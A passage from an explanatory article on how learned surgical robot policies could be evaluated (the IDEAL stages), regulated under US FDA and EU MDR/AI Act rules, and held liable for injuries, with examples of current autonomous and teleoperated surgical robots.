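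The saving depends on staged errors being as hard to notice as real ones. A surgeon who knows the robot will soon make a mistake is also more alert than one who has watched it succeed for a year. No surgeon can undo a wrong cut, so this reasoning works best for steps such as retraction, where there is usually time to intervene.

### From the laboratory to a comparative trial

The sequence used to test drugs, from small safety studies to randomised trials, doesn't fit surgery well. As *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains, results depend on the surgeon's skill, teams keep changing a new technique as they learn, and strong preferences among surgeons and patients can make randomisation difficult. The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009, offers a sequence designed for surgery: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Researchers have since added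 a stage 0 for work done before the first patient is treated.

The last column of this table shows how a gallbladder robot might go through the stages.

| IDEAL stage | Purpose | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | Find failures before any patient is at risk | Simulation, bench tests, removed tissue and live animals |
| 1, idea | Proof of concept in fewer than ten carefully selected patients | The robot holds the gallbladder aside while a surgeon watches |
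| 2a, development | Refine the technique in a few selected patients | The team improves the handover check and records every change |
| 2b, exploration | Study more patients and agree on what a trial should measure | Several hospitals let the robot place clips and record the same complications |
| 3, assessment | Compare the new method with an alternative | Patients are randomly assigned to clipping by the robot or by a surgeon |
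| 4, long-term study | Look for rare and late harm | A registry follows bile duct injuries for years |

In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues cite advice to examine a robot's AI components separately before testing the whole system in simulation. Separate tests would have been useful for the rabbit robot, whose phase predictor failed even though the policy worked.

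In stages 1 and 2a, researchers can use DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first live clinical tests of AI decision support. It lists what a study should disclose but doesn't set a success rate above which a system counts as safe. It is meant for software that advises clinicians. For a robot that moves by itself, a useful report would also need to include every takeover, every small correction by the surgeon, and the exact software version.

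Large training sets can make a system seem more mature than it is. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to AI, points out that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live clinical use. The 780 hours of recordings in the Open-H collection, for instance, don't count as 780 hours of safe operation by a robot.

Hospitals don't always wait for the later stages of evaluation. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms*, a 2023 review, found that most platforms had evidence only from stages 0 to 2b. Only Intuitive's had a full evaluation, after more than 20 years on the market. Surgeons controlled these robots, so a learned policy would add new risks to equipment that often already lacks long-term evidence.

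### The rules in the United States

To test a significant-risk device that it can't yet sell, a company normally needs an investigational device exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and approval from a research ethics board. A robot that cuts tissue by itself would almost certainly pose a significant risk. The application for an exemption includes a study plan and the results of earlier laboratory and animal tests. No fixed number of successful animal operations earns an exemption, so the FDA has to judge whether the evidence justifies the risk to the first patients.

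A company can then seek permission to sell the device by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and a device authorized this way can serve as a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices.

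Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 robots, of which 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical test data, and the more autonomous robots had it more often. All three robots at Level 3 autonomy had clinical data, compared with three of the four at Level 2 and 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

The 510(k) route allows a problem called predicate creep. One company might win clearance for a robot that moves a camera. A second might then win clearance for a robot that holds tissue by showing that it resembles the first, and a third for a robot that places clips by showing that it resembles the second. Each change seems small, but the third robot can cause injuries that the first could not. Lee and colleagues report that some observers expect the FDA to require premarket approval for Levels 4 and 5, which would require stronger evidence but raise costs, especially for small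 companies.

Guzman and colleagues propose sorting surgical technology by risk. Their highest tier includes systems that can start an irreversible action on their own. These would need De Novo classification or premarket approval, extensive clinical trials, monthly performance reports and conditions under which the system shuts down automatically. But the proposal gives the minimum number of procedures in a trial only as "X". The rule of three could help regulators set that number once they decide how rare an injury has to be.

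#### When the policy changes

Developers are likely to change a learned policy after it reaches hospitals, as they collect more demonstrations or improve the simulator. A company can get such changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Guzman and colleagues list its three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol with criteria that each new version must meet, and an assessment of benefits and risks.

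A change plan that required only a lower prediction error would have allowed the most dangerous version of the rabbit policy. A better plan would run every new version through the same closed-loop tests, which would cover difficult anatomy and failures that earlier versions had learned to avoid.

None of these routes depends on whether a policy learned in a simulator or from demonstrations, and neither do Guzman and colleagues' tiers. The FDA looks at what the device is for, how risky it is and whether a suitable predicate exists. But a reviewer could reasonably ask for different evidence in the two cases. For a simulator-trained policy, this would include the reward and a comparison of simulated and real results. For a policy trained on demonstrations, it would include the demonstrators' own results and the cases left out, such as the unusual anatomy that SRT-H's developers excluded.

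### The rules in the European Union

In the European Union, a surgical robot with AI will have to comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires most devices with AI to be assessed before sale by an independent organisation called a notified body. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI Act classifies a device as high-risk if it needs this assessment and the AI is either the device itself or one of its safety components.

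The high-risk duties cover training data, risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, activity logs, accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Kind of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
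|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Besides the delay, device makers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through the Medical Device Regulation alone, and the European Parliament had proposed a change in that direction. Industrial AI was exempted but medical devices weren't, and the device makers' trade association, MedTech Europe, complained about this in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

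The overlap between the two laws may still shrink. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new power for the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where a product law already has equivalent ones. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Until these changes take effect, manufacturers have to prepare for both laws.

The Omnibus also excludes from the definition of a safety component any AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless a malfunction would endanger health. This exclusion might cover a program that schedules the robot's maintenance, but it would not cover a policy that moves an instrument inside a patient.

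European law, like American law, doesn't classify a robot's control policy by how it was trained, but its rules on training data could still require different paperwork. A company that uses demonstrations might have to document who recorded them and which patients they represent. A company that trains in a simulator gets its data from a model of tissue, so it would have the less familiar task of justifying the range of stiffness, anatomy and bleeding in that model.

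### What hospitals use now

Robots already perform some irreversible actions on patients by themselves, but they follow programmed plans. Among the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete, TSolution One mills bone, and the ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. *Surgery 4.0* gives the example of laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place, and the laser then reshapes the eye in a programmed sequence.

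These systems work on targets that are rigid, held still or mapped beforehand, but a gallbladder moves and changes shape whenever an instrument pulls on it. *Surgery 4.0* rates the autonomy of robotic bone milling at Level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues rate it at Level 3.

Machine learning plays a smaller part so far. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose makers reported machine learning to the FDA, and three more whose makers advertised it although it didn't appear in the FDA summaries. One of those three was the ARTAS, whose maker says it learns patterns while mapping hair follicles.

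Guzman and colleagues list several newer clearances. Moon Surgical's Maestro uses AI to track instruments and control the endoscope. Two surgeon-controlled robots received De Novo authorization, the miniature robot MIRA for bowel surgery and CMR Surgical's Versius for gallbladder removal. Maestro is the closest of these to the learned systems described here, but it doesn't cut or clip.

As of late 2026, no learned policy appears to have operated on a patient's tissue by itself. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a May 2026 review which found that the most advanced soft-tissue demonstrations had been done only on removed tissue or in animals. The newest da Vinci robot received European clearance for instruments that let surgeons feel pushing and pulling forces, but the surgeon still controls every movement.

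#### Humanoid robots under human control

In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from live pigs. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* describes two successful operations, one by a robot working beside a human surgeon and the other by two robots working together.

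Surgeons controlled every movement from a console, so the operations tested the inexpensive hardware, not the safety of a learned policy. The basic robot costs about $13,500, or more than $67,000 with suitable hands, compared with at least half a million dollars for a da Vinci. It responded with delays of hundreds of milliseconds, while surgeons ideally want less than 150. The team also had to stop several times to recalibrate the robots.

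A teleoperated robot can record demonstrations, so cheaper hardware might make training data easier to collect. A policy trained on such recordings would still need its own tests, starting at stage 0.

### Who is responsible for an injury?

If a robot clips the main bile duct instead of the gallbladder's own duct, several parties could be at fault, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) explain in a second SAGES white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*.

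The manufacturer could be liable if it designed or tested the policy badly, or if it knew that the training recordings excluded unusual anatomy and didn't warn anyone. The hospital could be liable if it used the robot for an operation outside its approved purpose, or failed to install an update. The surgeon could be negligent for letting the robot continue when a reasonably careful surgeon would have seen that it had the wrong tube. Contracts may shift some of the cost, for example if a hospital agrees to cover a manufacturer's losses.

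There is little legal precedent for surgical AI, but courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty software or guidelines. Surgeons seem to expect this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* cites focus groups in which 18 surgeons in Europe and the United States accepted that they remain responsible when they use AI but were unsure about the manufacturer's liability.

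This could be unfair to a surgeon who only supervises. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians may take the blame for errors they have limited control over. If an instrument can move 75 mm before the surgeon has time to react, the surgeon's presence doesn't mean the injury was avoidable. A court could use the robot's logs to establish what it did, what warning it gave and how long the surgeon had to stop it.

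Liability could instead shift away from clinicians as autonomy increases, as in the licensing proposal for clinical AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* suggests that it may shift to developers or institutions. The American Medical Association went further, stating in guidance cited by *A Delphi consensus statement for digital surgery* that the creators of autonomous AI should assume liability.

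Hashimoto and colleagues don't discuss the people who supplied the demonstrations. A demonstrator doesn't treat the injured patient and often has no say in how the manufacturer uses the recordings. The manufacturer selects the recordings, may edit them and decides when the policy is ready, so it is usually the more plausible defendant. The case against a supplier would be stronger if the supplier had misdescribed the data, for instance by presenting a research assistant's recordings as an expert surgeon's.

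It would be hard to link an injury to one person's recordings. SRT-H learned from thousands of demonstrations, and the Open-H collection combines data from more than 50 institutions. An investigator could retrain the policy without the suspect recordings and see whether the error disappears. Training involves chance, so they would need to train several copies with the recordings and several without. This would be possible only if the manufacturer had kept the original data and a record of who supplied each part.
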